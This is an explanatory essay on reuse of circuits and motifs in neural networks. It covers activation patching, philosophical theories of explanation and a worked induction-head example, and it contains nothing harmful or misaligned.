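# Reusable circuits and motifs in neural networks: why reuse matters for explaining systematic effects across inputs

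## What features, circuits and motifs are, and three kinds of reuse

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that do it. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Listing the weights would not explain the behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, say that an explanation should identify structures, which they call circuits and motifs, that are reusable, so that manipulating them has systematic effects across many inputs and conditions. Here, an effect is systematic when an account of the structure predicts it over a whole class of inputs, including inputs that weren't used to find the structure.

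A network might use entirely separate parts for every behaviour, with one set for completing names and another for answering questions about colours. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, call this the most pessimistic case. In that case, having a circuit for every task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model. At the time, there was some evidence that a few very general parts recur, such as induction heads (which continue a sequence that has appeared before), but it was unclear whether anything larger did.

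### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from language models with a design called the transformer. Later work on circuits relies on the description of this design in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

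The model then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the two weight matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Where the information comes from and what the head copies are therefore separate matters. An MLP block moves nothing between positions. It transforms the information at a single one, using a large number of simple units called neurons.

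Each part adds its output to the stream, so the final vector at a position is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. A last step converts this vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. Because each part adds to the stream, the output of a head in layer 3 stays there unless a later part cancels it, and can directly influence a part in layer 20.

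A "component" here means an attention head or a whole MLP block. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. The choice of unit matters a good deal for measuring reuse.

### Features, circuits, motifs and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current use, along with "circuit" and "motif", in a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One of its examples is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation. Features in language models may correspond to parts of speech or named entities.

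Olah and colleagues treat a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, so a feature need not sit in one neuron. The network represents the feature strongly when its activations (the values its units take on a given input) point far along that direction. This is a working hypothesis with known exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes how some language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles rather than single directions. Bereska and Gavves also doubt that every feature must match a human concept.

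Individual neurons are often a mess. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no shared property behind the three. Their explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features overlap in the same units. Suppose that the activation vector h is a mixture of features, h = a_1·f_1 + a_2·f_2 + ..., where each f is a direction of length one and each a is the strength of that feature. Reading off the first feature means taking the dot product with f_1, which gives

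h·f_1 = a_1 + a_2·(f_2·f_1) + ...

If the directions are perpendicular, every term after a_1 is zero. But a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, while the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network that uses these extra directions can represent many more features, but the leftover terms in the sum cause interference. The interference is small when features rarely occur together. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer and spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs in the next. Switching off one of those neurons to study dog detection will also disturb car detection.

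A circuit is a subgraph of connected parts that causes a given behaviour. In the vision work, the parts are features and the connections are the weights between them. The car detector draws on wheel features at the bottom of its field of view and window features at the top. In transformers, the parts are usually components such as attention heads, and the connections run through the residual stream. Researchers who report a circuit do not usually claim that it is the smallest subgraph that could produce the behaviour.

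A motif is more abstract than a circuit. It is a wiring pattern or way of computing that recurs in different places, and each occurrence is an instance of it. Olah and colleagues borrowed the word from systems biology, where understanding one motif helps researchers understand every network that contains it. They thought motifs might matter more than individual circuits in the long run. One of their motifs is "unioning over cases". For example, InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines them into neurons that respond to either. Bereska and Gavves define motifs partly by their recurrence across different models, but that is a separate question and isn't part of the definition here.

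### Intervening on a part

To find out what a part does, researchers change it and watch the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, put the common interventions into one formula. Let m be some measure of the output on input x, let z be the part in question, let z_1 be the value it naturally takes, and let z_2 be a replacement. The effect of the part is

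m(x | z = z_1) − m(x | do(z = z_2))

where "do" means that the experimenter forces the value. In ablation, z_2 is zero or an average over many inputs, which removes the part's contribution. In activation patching, z_2 is the value that the same part took on a different input.

Ablation is crude because it doesn't isolate one piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations on even a short prompt carry many pieces of information at once (that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, which landmark it is), so removing a part disturbs the output if the part matters for any of them. Patching between two similar prompts isolates what differs between them.

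A third intervention adds a vector to the activations without removing what is already there. It changes h to h + α·v, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. Bereska and Gavves take the success of this kind of steering as a practical sign that many features are directions. Steering also gives a simple example of a systematic effect. If v stands for "France rather than Germany", adding it to a prompt about Germany should shift the answers to questions about both the capital and the language. An account of v that correctly predicts only the shift for the capital does not describe a feature of the country.

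Millière and Buckner explain patching with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The experimenter runs the model on the France prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the Germany prompt, and then runs the Germany prompt again with one part's output replaced by the saved value from France. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Berlin". Say that it is +4 on the France prompt, −4 on the Germany prompt and 0 after the patch (the numbers are invented). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the change by the gap between the two ordinary runs:

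(0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.5

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the France behaviour. So patching this part alone moves the model halfway to that behaviour.

That is a causal finding, but a narrow one. The part's output differs between the two prompts, and the difference pushes the model towards "Paris" over "Berlin".

The logit difference could have risen because the logit for "Paris" went up or because the logit for "Berlin" went down. If only "Berlin" fell, the model's top answer might now be some third city. The measure also doesn't detect parts of the model that do the same thing on both prompts. For example, some part presumably determines that the answer should be a capital and not a currency, but patching it changes nothing. Finding it would require a different pair of prompts.

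A part can also have a large effect without computing the answer. A part late in the network already reflects what earlier parts did on the France prompt, so it may only pass their result along.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying from the France prompt into the Germany prompt tests whether a part is sufficient to bring "Paris" back, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to keep "Paris" there. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If the model needs two parts together, restoring either one alone does nothing, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If either part is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking only one does nothing. This second case occurs in practice because some models have backup heads that become active when researchers disable the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a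 measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which made the original part look much less important than it was.

How researchers alter the prompt can also change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key word for a similar one, as in the France and Germany pair, with adding random noise to that word's vector. When they looked for the MLP blocks behind factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 and the swap produced hardly any peak. They suspect noise puts the network into states it never enters on ordinary text, and they recommend the swap.

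Most important for the question of reuse, a patch that works on one prompt pair, such as France and Germany, is not guaranteed to work on another, such as Peru and Chile, let alone on a different task. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of these methods for non-experts, explains that in practice researchers sweep across layers, token positions and many prompt pairs. A claim of systematic effects requires at least this range of tests.

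### Three things that "reuse" can mean

Sometimes the same component serves many inputs of one task. Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, identified the top 10% of components for each example, and measured how much of each example's circuit came from components that appeared in at least half of the examples. The median was 88.6% with one scoring method and 78.4% with another. High scores on this test don't show that tasks share components, because even in the pessimistic case, where every task has its own separate components, a network would score 100%. A recurring component may also be unimportant. On a Boolean logic task, reuse was high, but removing the shared components did little more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type.

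The same part can also serve different tasks, which bears directly on the pessimistic case. Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in the language model GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names ("Robert gave a ring to", after a sentence about Matthew and Robert). In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. Of the most important 2% of attention heads for each task, 25 out of 32 (78%) were the same. However, two tasks may share heads only because their answers have the same format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this possibility about its own comparison of two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", and sensibly concludes from earlier studies that neither reuse nor its absence should be presumed in a new setting.

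Finally, the same wiring pattern can occur in different places. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, one for each orientation. Simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer excite each of them when the orientations match and inhibit it when they are opposed, and the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation. Each detector has its own weights, so deleting one leaves the others intact, whereas deleting a head that two tasks share ought to damage both. The explanation still carries over between instances of a motif, so someone who understands one curve detector can predict how its neighbours are wired and what a corresponding edit to them would do.

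Universality, the recurrence of features and circuits across separately trained models, is distinct from these three kinds of reuse. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in several vision networks and suspected that the pattern is general, though they described their evidence as anecdotal. Bereska and Gavves distinguish a strong and a weak version of universality. In the strong version, the same core features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways on similar tasks and data. In the weak version, models converge on similar solutions but implement them with different features and circuits. They find support only for the weak version.

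Neither universality nor reuse inside one model implies the other. Two networks could learn the same set of single-purpose circuits, and a network that used one head for every task could be the only one that did. Merullo and colleagues found evidence of both universality and reuse. GPT-2 Medium has the circuit for the name task that earlier researchers had discovered in GPT-2 Small, which is evidence of universality. The name task and the colour task also share 25 heads inside GPT-2 Medium, which is evidence of reuse.

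## Why explanations aim at parts that recur

Researchers would have far more work to do if every task in a network had its own separate parts, but their explanations wouldn't necessarily be worse. The case for looking for reuse also depends on the claim that an account of a recurring part explains more than an account of a part that matters once. Philosophers of science have argued about claims like this for decades, mostly using examples from gases, falling bodies and plants. Their arguments don't all support the same kinds of reuse.

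### Invariance under intervention

The philosopher James Woodward ties explanation to control. Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation traces how one thing depends on another, and that it must rest on a generalisation that is invariant, meaning that it stays true under certain changes. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use this idea to work out why some explanations are deeper than others. One of their examples is a formula for the height of a plant:

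Y = a_1·X_1 + a_2·X_2 + U

Here X_1 is the amount of water, X_2 is the amount of fertiliser and U stands for unknown sources of error. On this view, the formula is explanatory if giving the plant a little more water really would change its height by a_1 times the extra amount, even though nobody would call it a law of nature. Someone who knows the formula can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A generalisation that holds under no such intervention explains nothing, and among those that hold under some, some explain more than others. A theory of plant physiology would explain more than the formula because it would still hold in conditions where the formula fails.

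Hitchcock and Woodward list several ways for one generalisation to be more invariant than another. The most fundamental, they suggest, is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9·t² (in metres and seconds), still holds if someone drops a stone from slightly higher, but it fails on Mars and for heights that are large compared with the Earth's radius. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they cover these cases and explain why the number on Earth is 4.9.

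The same step is possible in a transformer. Suppose that removing an attention head lowers the logit difference by 2 on one sentence template and by 0.5 on another (the numbers are invented). "This head contributes 2" is true only of the first template. Now suppose the head gives 0.8 of its attention to the relevant name in the first template and 0.2 in the second. The rule "contribution = 2.5 × attention" covers both. It includes the variable that made the choice of template, previously a background condition, affect the result. The rule predicts a contribution of 1.25 on any template where the attention is 0.5, and a researcher can test this by forcing the attention to that value.

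The way an experimenter sets a variable also matters. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine someone who waters a plant with a high-pressure hose and damages it, which reveals little about how the plant's height depends on water. Ablation carries a similar risk, because setting a part's output to zero can put later parts into states that never occur in normal running. Hitchcock and Woodward also imagine someone who pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. "Total water" is too coarse a variable here, because timing matters as well. A whole attention head may likewise be too coarse if it carries several pieces of information at once.

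Hitchcock and Woodward argue that a part found everywhere need not give deeper explanations than a part found in one place. They distinguish a generalisation's invariance from its scope, which is the range of different objects it covers. They imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, and the other in a single species of snail. If the generalisations about both circuits hold under exactly the same interventions, those about the common circuit are no deeper, despite their much wider scope.

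For an artificial network, this distinction separates shared components from recurring wiring patterns. A new prompt puts the same network under different conditions, whereas a second snail is a different object. So if one component serves many inputs or tasks and the same account of it keeps holding, the account is invariant in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, with the task as one of the background conditions. If a wiring pattern recurs in another set of neurons, the account of it gains only scope. Their argument therefore supports looking for shared components but gives little reason to look for motifs. It also allows a head that serves a single task to have a perfectly good explanation, provided that its effect is stable across the inputs of that task.

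### What makes an effect systematic

Invariance gives "systematic effect" a more exact meaning. Let c be a part of the network, and let Δ(x) be the change in the output measure on input x when an experimenter sets c to a new value. An account of c is a claim about its job, such as "this head copies the name it attends to". The effect of c is systematic over a class of inputs if the account predicts Δ(x) for inputs in that class other than those used to find c.

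The average effect of an intervention doesn't show whether the effect is consistent across inputs. Suppose an experimenter doubles a head's output and measures the change in the logit difference on ten inputs. The change might be 1 on every input, or 10 on one input and 0 on the other nine. The mean is 1 in both cases, but predicting a rise of 1 for each input is exactly right only in the first. In the second, the prediction is off by 9 once and by 1 nine times, an average error of 1.8, which is larger than the average effect.

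An uneven effect can still be systematic. Perhaps the head responds to repeated names, and the input with the change of 10 is the only one in which a name occurs twice. Doubling the head's output should then change nothing on the other nine inputs, because the head is inactive on them, and a change of 1 on all ten would have counted against this account. Testing the account requires new inputs, some with a repeated name and some without. It should correctly predict the effect across them, including zero effect where the part's trigger is absent.

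A researcher could cheat by choosing the class of inputs afterwards. Hitchcock and Woodward describe a doctored version of Galileo's law:

h + (h − h_0)(h − h_1)...(h − h_n) = a·t²

The extra term is zero at the chosen heights h_0 to h_n, so the formula is right at those heights and wrong nearly everywhere else. They compare it to a broken watch that tells the right time twice a day, and they require a generalisation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. For a prompt, the closest equivalent is probably a set of small changes, such as other names, another verb or an extra sentence at the start. An account that holds for France, Germany and a few scattered pairs, but fails for those in between, would not meet this requirement.

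The prediction must also be specific to the part being studied. Removing almost any large part of a network harms many outputs, so correctly predicting that performance will drop is easy and doesn't show what the part does. A useful account predicts which answer becomes more likely, which becomes less likely, and how the result depends on the value the experimenter inserts.

Causal abstraction states this requirement formally. In *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), the explanation is a small causal model that a person can understand. The researcher assigns groups of units in the network to variables in the small model, and every intervention on a group of units must correspond to an intervention on its variable. In the small model for the capitals task, for example, "country" determines "answer". Setting "country" to France gives "Paris", so setting the corresponding units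 to the values they take for France should make the network answer "Paris" too. The small model gives a prediction for every intervention, including those that nobody has tried yet.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish accuracy, the probability that an explanation assigns to the data its makers had, from fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data they did not have. They compare these to performance on a training set and a test set. A systematic effect is a kind of fruitfulness in which the new data come from interventions. This restriction matters because people can predict many things they don't understand. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) gives the example of a forecaster who can use a barometer to predict a storm without understanding why storms happen. Intervening on the barometer by pushing its needle down would not bring rain.

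### Unification and the length of a description

Michael Friedman's own theory of explanation offers more support for motifs. He observes that the physical sciences mostly explain general regularities and only rarely single events. For example, they explain why water turns to steam when heated by relating its behaviour to that of molecules. He then asks why such explanations produce understanding. It can't be because they reduce strange things to familiar ones, since most people are familiar with refrigerators and few understand them. The explaining facts needn't be understood either, since physicists explain things by fundamental particles whose behaviour is a brute fact.

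His answer is that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. Before the kinetic theory of gases, for instance, physicists had to accept separate laws for how a gas's pressure, volume and temperature are related and for how fast gases diffuse. With the theory, they could derive both from the mechanics of molecules. Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, developed this idea into a theory about patterns of argument. In the passage that Hitchcock and Woodward quote, science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena "using the same patterns of derivation again and again".

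In a trained network, the brute facts are the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and critics have argued that such complexity makes a mechanistic explanation hopeless. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, reply that nobody needs to go through the weights one at a time, because a single pattern can involve many weights and recur many times, which greatly reduces the effective complexity. This argument applies to motifs as well as shared components, because it requires only that the same description fits in several places.

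An invented example shows how much reuse could shorten an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's conciseness by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down given a background theory. Suppose a model performs 1,000 tasks, each task uses 30 heads, and describing one head's role takes 500 bits. If every task has separate heads, the full description has to cover 30,000 roles. If all the tasks instead draw on the same 200 heads, and each head keeps its role across tasks, the researcher can describe each head once and then list the heads each task uses. Identifying one of the 200 heads takes log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits.

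| What the network is like | Roles | Pointers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads for every task | 30,000 × 500 | none | 15,000,000 |
| 200 shared heads, one role each | 200 × 500 | 30,000 × 7.6 | about 330,000 |
| 200 shared heads, ten roles each | 2,000 × 500 | 30,000 × 11 | about 1,330,000 |
| 200 shared heads, a new role in every task | 30,000 × 500 | 30,000 × 7.6 | about 15,230,000 |

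If each head has a fixed role, sharing makes the description about 45 times shorter than writing separate ones. If every head has ten different roles, the pointers must also specify the role, but the description is still about 11 times shorter. If the heads' roles change with every task, sharing saves nothing, because the researcher has to write all 30,000 descriptions and the pointers as well.

Overlap is seriously limited as evidence, because two tasks may share 80% of their heads whether or not those heads do the same job in both. A count of shared heads therefore needs a companion experiment that tests what the heads do in each task. The example also leaves out the connections between heads. If each task connects its heads in its own way, a researcher must also describe those connections separately for each task. Where the same connections recur as a motif, the researcher can describe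 the pattern once and refer back to it.

A description must be specific as well as short. "This head moves information between positions" is short, but it is true of every attention head in every transformer. Kitcher's theory faced the same problem, since a pattern that derives each statement from itself would cover every fact in science. He therefore required patterns to be stringent, meaning hard to satisfy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a more quantitative version. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and prefer one whose score no small edit can improve. A vague description of heads scores badly because it gives no particular probability to any experimental result.

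Ayonrinde and Jaburi define another quantity that bears directly on shared parts. They call it co-explanation, and it measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than for each alone:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x_1, x_2, ... | E) / (P(x_1 | E) · P(x_2 | E) · ...) ]

For example, a researcher might remove a head to see whether two tasks suffer. If an account treats the tasks as unrelated, damage to each has a probability of 0.5 and damage to both has a probability of 0.25. The ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities is 1, so the co-explanation is zero. If an account says the head does the same job in both tasks, either both will suffer or neither will. Damage to each task still has a probability of 0.5, but damage to both now does too. The co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit, because the result on one task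 now carries information about the other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that existing circuit explanations do poorly on unification and co-explanation. Researchers usually ask whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, omits anything necessary or includes anything superfluous. They ask this about one task at a time, so they don't rate explanations more highly for sharing parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanatory units that recur across tasks and domains within a model, and mention induction heads as an existing example.

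Unification has its own weakness, because it can favour a generalisation for covering more cases even if it gives us no more control over them. Hitchcock and Woodward join Galileo's law to the gas law with an "and". The combined statement covers both falling bodies and gases, but it explains the time a stone takes to fall no better than Galileo's law alone. They also consider a generalisation that covers the whole universe, that the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 3 kelvin in every region. It isn't clear what intervention would test this generalisation, and they don't count it as explanatory.

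Another objection to Kitcher's account is that a less unified explanation still seems to be an explanation. Kitcher can deny that birth-control pills explain why a man called Jones does not become pregnant, because a system of explanations that appeals to Jones's sex is more unified. But if being less unified were enough to disqualify an explanation, Galileo's law would have stopped explaining anything once Newton had a more unified theory, which seems wrong. By the same reasoning, a circuit that serves one task would explain nothing as soon as someone found a more general account. It is more sensible to require causal evidence first and treat unification as a further merit. A single-purpose circuit that passes the causal test still explains its task, while a shared one also saves some of the work of explaining other tasks.

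### Regular mechanisms and one-off mechanisms

Another argument is that recurrence is part of what makes something a mechanism. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. By "regular" they meant that a mechanism works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. Millière and Buckner take their general picture of mechanistic explanation from this account. They contrast it with mere redescription, such as calling a language model a next-token predictor or writing it out as one enormous mathematical function. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts, what each does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour, which shows people where to intervene.

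If a mechanism must be regular by definition, an event that happens only once has no mechanism. Several philosophers found this hard to accept. James Bogen pointed out in 2005 that the mechanism by which one nerve cell releases a chemical signal to another fails more often than it succeeds, but still explains the release when it succeeds. In 2010, Stuart Glennan went further and described one-off arrangements that he called ephemeral mechanisms. His example was the literary critic Roland Barthes, who died in 1980 after a laundry van hit him in a Paris street. Barthes and the van came together by chance in a way that will never recur, but this still explains his death.

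Holly Andersen defended regularity in 2012, though in a broader form. She argued that regularity comes in several kinds, and that a mechanism can be regular at some stages and chancy at others. Her approach suits Bogen's nerve cells, which can be unreliable at one step and dependable at the rest. Even Glennan's case contains plenty of regularity at a lower level, since vans and bodies interact according to stable generalisations and only their configuration was unique. So the dispute is more about whether the whole arrangement has to recur than about whether explanation needs anything stable.

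Part of this dispute is easy to settle for artificial networks. With fixed weights and an identical prompt, a network repeats the same computation, apart from rounding differences and any random choice among likely tokens at the end. Every path through it, however strange, is therefore regular in a weak sense. A set of parts that only completes one memorised software licence would work every time and fully explain that completion, but it would not help with any other text. The set would satisfy Machamer, Darden and Craver's requirement, so satisfying it does not show that parts are reused across different inputs.

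Because some mechanisms are one-off, reuse can't be a condition on every explanation. How much recurrence an explanation needs depends on what it has to explain. A path that serves only one output may fully explain why a model printed a particular private telephone number, but no collection of unrelated paths would explain how the model completes names in general. Most questions in mechanistic interpretability are of the general type, and Friedman's remark about regularities applies to those.

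### Explaining one output and explaining a procedure

People can easily mistake an accurate account of one run for an account of the general procedure. A record of a driver's route on one Tuesday may get every turn right and still not show whether she was following a map, avoiding traffic or driving from habit. We could tell which only by seeing what she does when a road is closed.

Kästner and Crook give an example from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, the model classified it as a phone. A method that highlights the influential parts of an image would correctly pick out the label in this image, but it would not explain why a written word outweighs the object. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond to a concept both in pictures and in writing. This finding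 made it easy to predict how the model would respond to other labels on other objects, which ordinary reliability testing had not revealed.

From cases like this, Kästner and Crook argue that explaining single outputs one at a time will never add up to an understanding of how the whole system works. "Never" may be too strong, since a general account has to start from particular runs. Researchers can trace several runs, guess at the procedure they share, and test the guess on runs they have not traced. Until that test succeeds, they have explained only the runs they traced.

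Even explanations meant to be general can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two research groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Each explanation fit enough of the evidence to persuade the group that produced it, so choosing between them requires finding an intervention for which they predict different results.

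### Parts that serve everything

Recurrence alone does not make a part of a network a good explanation. Every output of a transformer depends on the final conversion into logits, but this step explains almost nothing about why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Berlin", because it performs the same conversion for both.

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, distinguishes the stability of a causal relationship from its specificity. A relationship is stable if it holds when background conditions change. Its specificity depends partly on how close it comes to the ideal of one cause with one effect. The final conversion is very stable but not at all specific. Some circuit studies now measure a version of specificity by testing how much more a circuit matters to its own task than to others.

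The objection is strongest against accounts that only name a shared part. A head used in dozens of tasks can still explain why two answers differ if the information it carries varies with the input. Suppose a head copies whichever name it attends to. It performs the same operation in every task, but replacing "Robert" with "Matthew" in its output should shift the answer from the first name to the second. Knowing what the head copies therefore lets us predict a specific result for each name, which we could not do if we knew only that the head is essential to forty tasks.

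Editing a shared head to change one behaviour is likely to change the other behaviours that depend on it. Sharing helps someone who wants to understand the model, since one account covers many effects, but someone who wants to remove a single behaviour would find a single-purpose part much more convenient. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers' goals should help determine how they divide a network into parts. They reject the assumption that there is one true division to discover. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one.

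Williams and colleagues take their main example from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations into separate features. The experimenter chooses the maximum number of features, and when that number is raised, what looked like one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues think this may only reflect different levels of description, each useful for something. Many researchers instead regard it as a defect, because they assume there are true features yet to be found.

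The amount of reuse in a network may depend partly on the chosen unit. A broad feature for "place name" might serve a hundred tasks, while narrower features for rivers, capitals and streets serve a few each. At the extreme, if the entire network were treated as one part, every task would share it and reuse would be 100%, but the description of that part's role would be as long as the description of the network.

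This doesn't make the choice of parts arbitrary. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the companion paper to *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be falsifiable and to refer to real entities inside the model. This requirement is compatible with pluralism because several divisions could meet it, just as organs and cells are both real. A broad feature and its narrower pieces can both have systematic effects. But a researcher can't measure reuse with one unit, test interventions with another, and then treat the two results as if they concerned the same parts.

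## The induction circuit: one mechanism that serves many inputs

The induction circuit continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If a story mentions a "blue ox" and the word "blue" comes up again, the circuit makes "ox" more likely as the next token. Two attention heads in different layers do this for ordinary words, surnames and nonsense strings alike. The mechanism is simple enough that researchers can predict what breaking it should do, and on which inputs.

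### How the two heads work together

The earlier of the two is a previous-token head, which copies each token's identity into the next position. Let e(t) be the starting vector of token t, and let P be the head's W_O multiplied by its W_V. Once this head has run, the residual stream at position j is

x_j = e(t_j) + P · e(t_{j−1})

The first term is the token's own vector, and the second is a record of the previous token. P puts the record in different dimensions, so later parts can read each one separately.

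The later head is the induction head. Like every attention head, it computes a query from the current position i and a key from each position j that it can attend to, including its own. The score is their dot product (real transformers also divide it by a constant):

s_ij = (W_Q · x_i) · (W_K · x_j)

In an induction head, W_Q reads the current token while W_K reads the stored predecessor. The score is therefore high where the predecessor is the same as the current token, and low elsewhere. A function called the softmax converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

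A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The head then copies from the positions it attends to:

output_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · e(t_j)

Here W_V reads the token at position j but not the record of its predecessor. When the model converts the final vector into logits, the head's output raises the logit of t_j. The head therefore attends to position j based on the predecessor recorded there, and copies t_j.

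The circuit needs two layers because a head computes each score only from the vectors at two positions. In the first layer, these vectors contain no information about neighbouring tokens, so a first-layer head cannot find "the token that came after blue".

### A worked example

Suppose a model reads six tokens: a start marker, "blue", "ox", "ran", "past" and "blue". It has to predict what follows the second "blue". For illustration, let a match score 4 and anything else score 0.

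| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Score | Attention | Attention without the earlier head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 2 | blue | start marker | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 3 | ox | blue | 4 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 4 | ran | ox | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 5 | past | ran | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 6 | blue | past | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the match receives 54.6 / (54.6 + 5), or 0.92, of the attention. If full attention to a token would raise its logit by 5, "ox" gains 4.6 and "ran" gains 0.1, a logit difference of 4.5.

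Ablating the earlier head removes every stored predecessor. All six scores become 0, and the attention to "ox" falls to 1/6, or 0.17. "Ox" and "ran" now gain 0.8 each, so the logit difference falls to 0. The induction head now slightly favours "blue", because "blue" occupies two of the six positions. Replacing the earlier head's output with one average vector would have the same effect as setting it to zero, because every position would still have the same score and receive an equal share of attention.

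The account also predicts that halving the earlier head's output would lower the matching score to 2 and the attention to 0.60. If an experimenter instead erased "blue" as the recorded predecessor of "ox" and wrote it as the predecessor of "ran", the induction head should give 0.92 of its attention to "ran" and promote that word.

These shares depend on the length of the text. Among 500 positions, a single match with a score of 4 would receive only 0.10 of the attention and would need a score of about 8.6 to receive 0.92. A head that works on long texts must therefore have a much larger gap between the scores of matches and non-matches than this one does.

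### Which inputs the account covers

The calculation doesn't depend on the word "blue". If the text repeated "green" after an earlier "green fig", the scores and the drop would be the same, because W_Q and W_K together compare the identities of two tokens rather than storing which words go together. The rule is general, although in a trained model the match is presumably a little stronger for some tokens than for others.

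Elhage and colleagues describe how attention heads in one-layer models can also copy an earlier token, but only where statistics learned in training make it a plausible successor to the current one. Because such a head stores associations, it makes odd mistakes. If it raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", it must also raise that of "keep ... in bay".

On this account, removing the earlier head should not change what the induction head does when no token repeats. In the toy example, the attention would be 0.17 everywhere with or without the earlier head. A trained head that finds no match usually attends to the start marker instead, where there is little to copy, so it adds almost nothing to the stream.

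The model's output might still change on such a text, because other parts of the model may use the same record. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes retrieval from a text as writing and then reading. Writing applies the same rule at every position, and only reading is conditional. For example, a part that distinguishes "York" after "New" from "York" elsewhere could read the record even if the text contains no repetition. A cleaner test would remove the record only from the induction head's keys.

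The softmax also works when there are several matches. If "blue" has occurred four times, followed three times by "ox" and once by "hen", each match receives an almost equal share of the attention, so "ox" gets about three times as much as "hen". *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a version of the circuit that does this, called a statistical induction head. One attention layer pairs each state in a sequence with the state before it. The next layer selects the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one and reproduces their frequencies.

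The account predicts particular mistakes too. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". An induction head should promote "Dursley" all three times. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a model became worse at predicting this "Potter" during the short period of training in which induction heads form.

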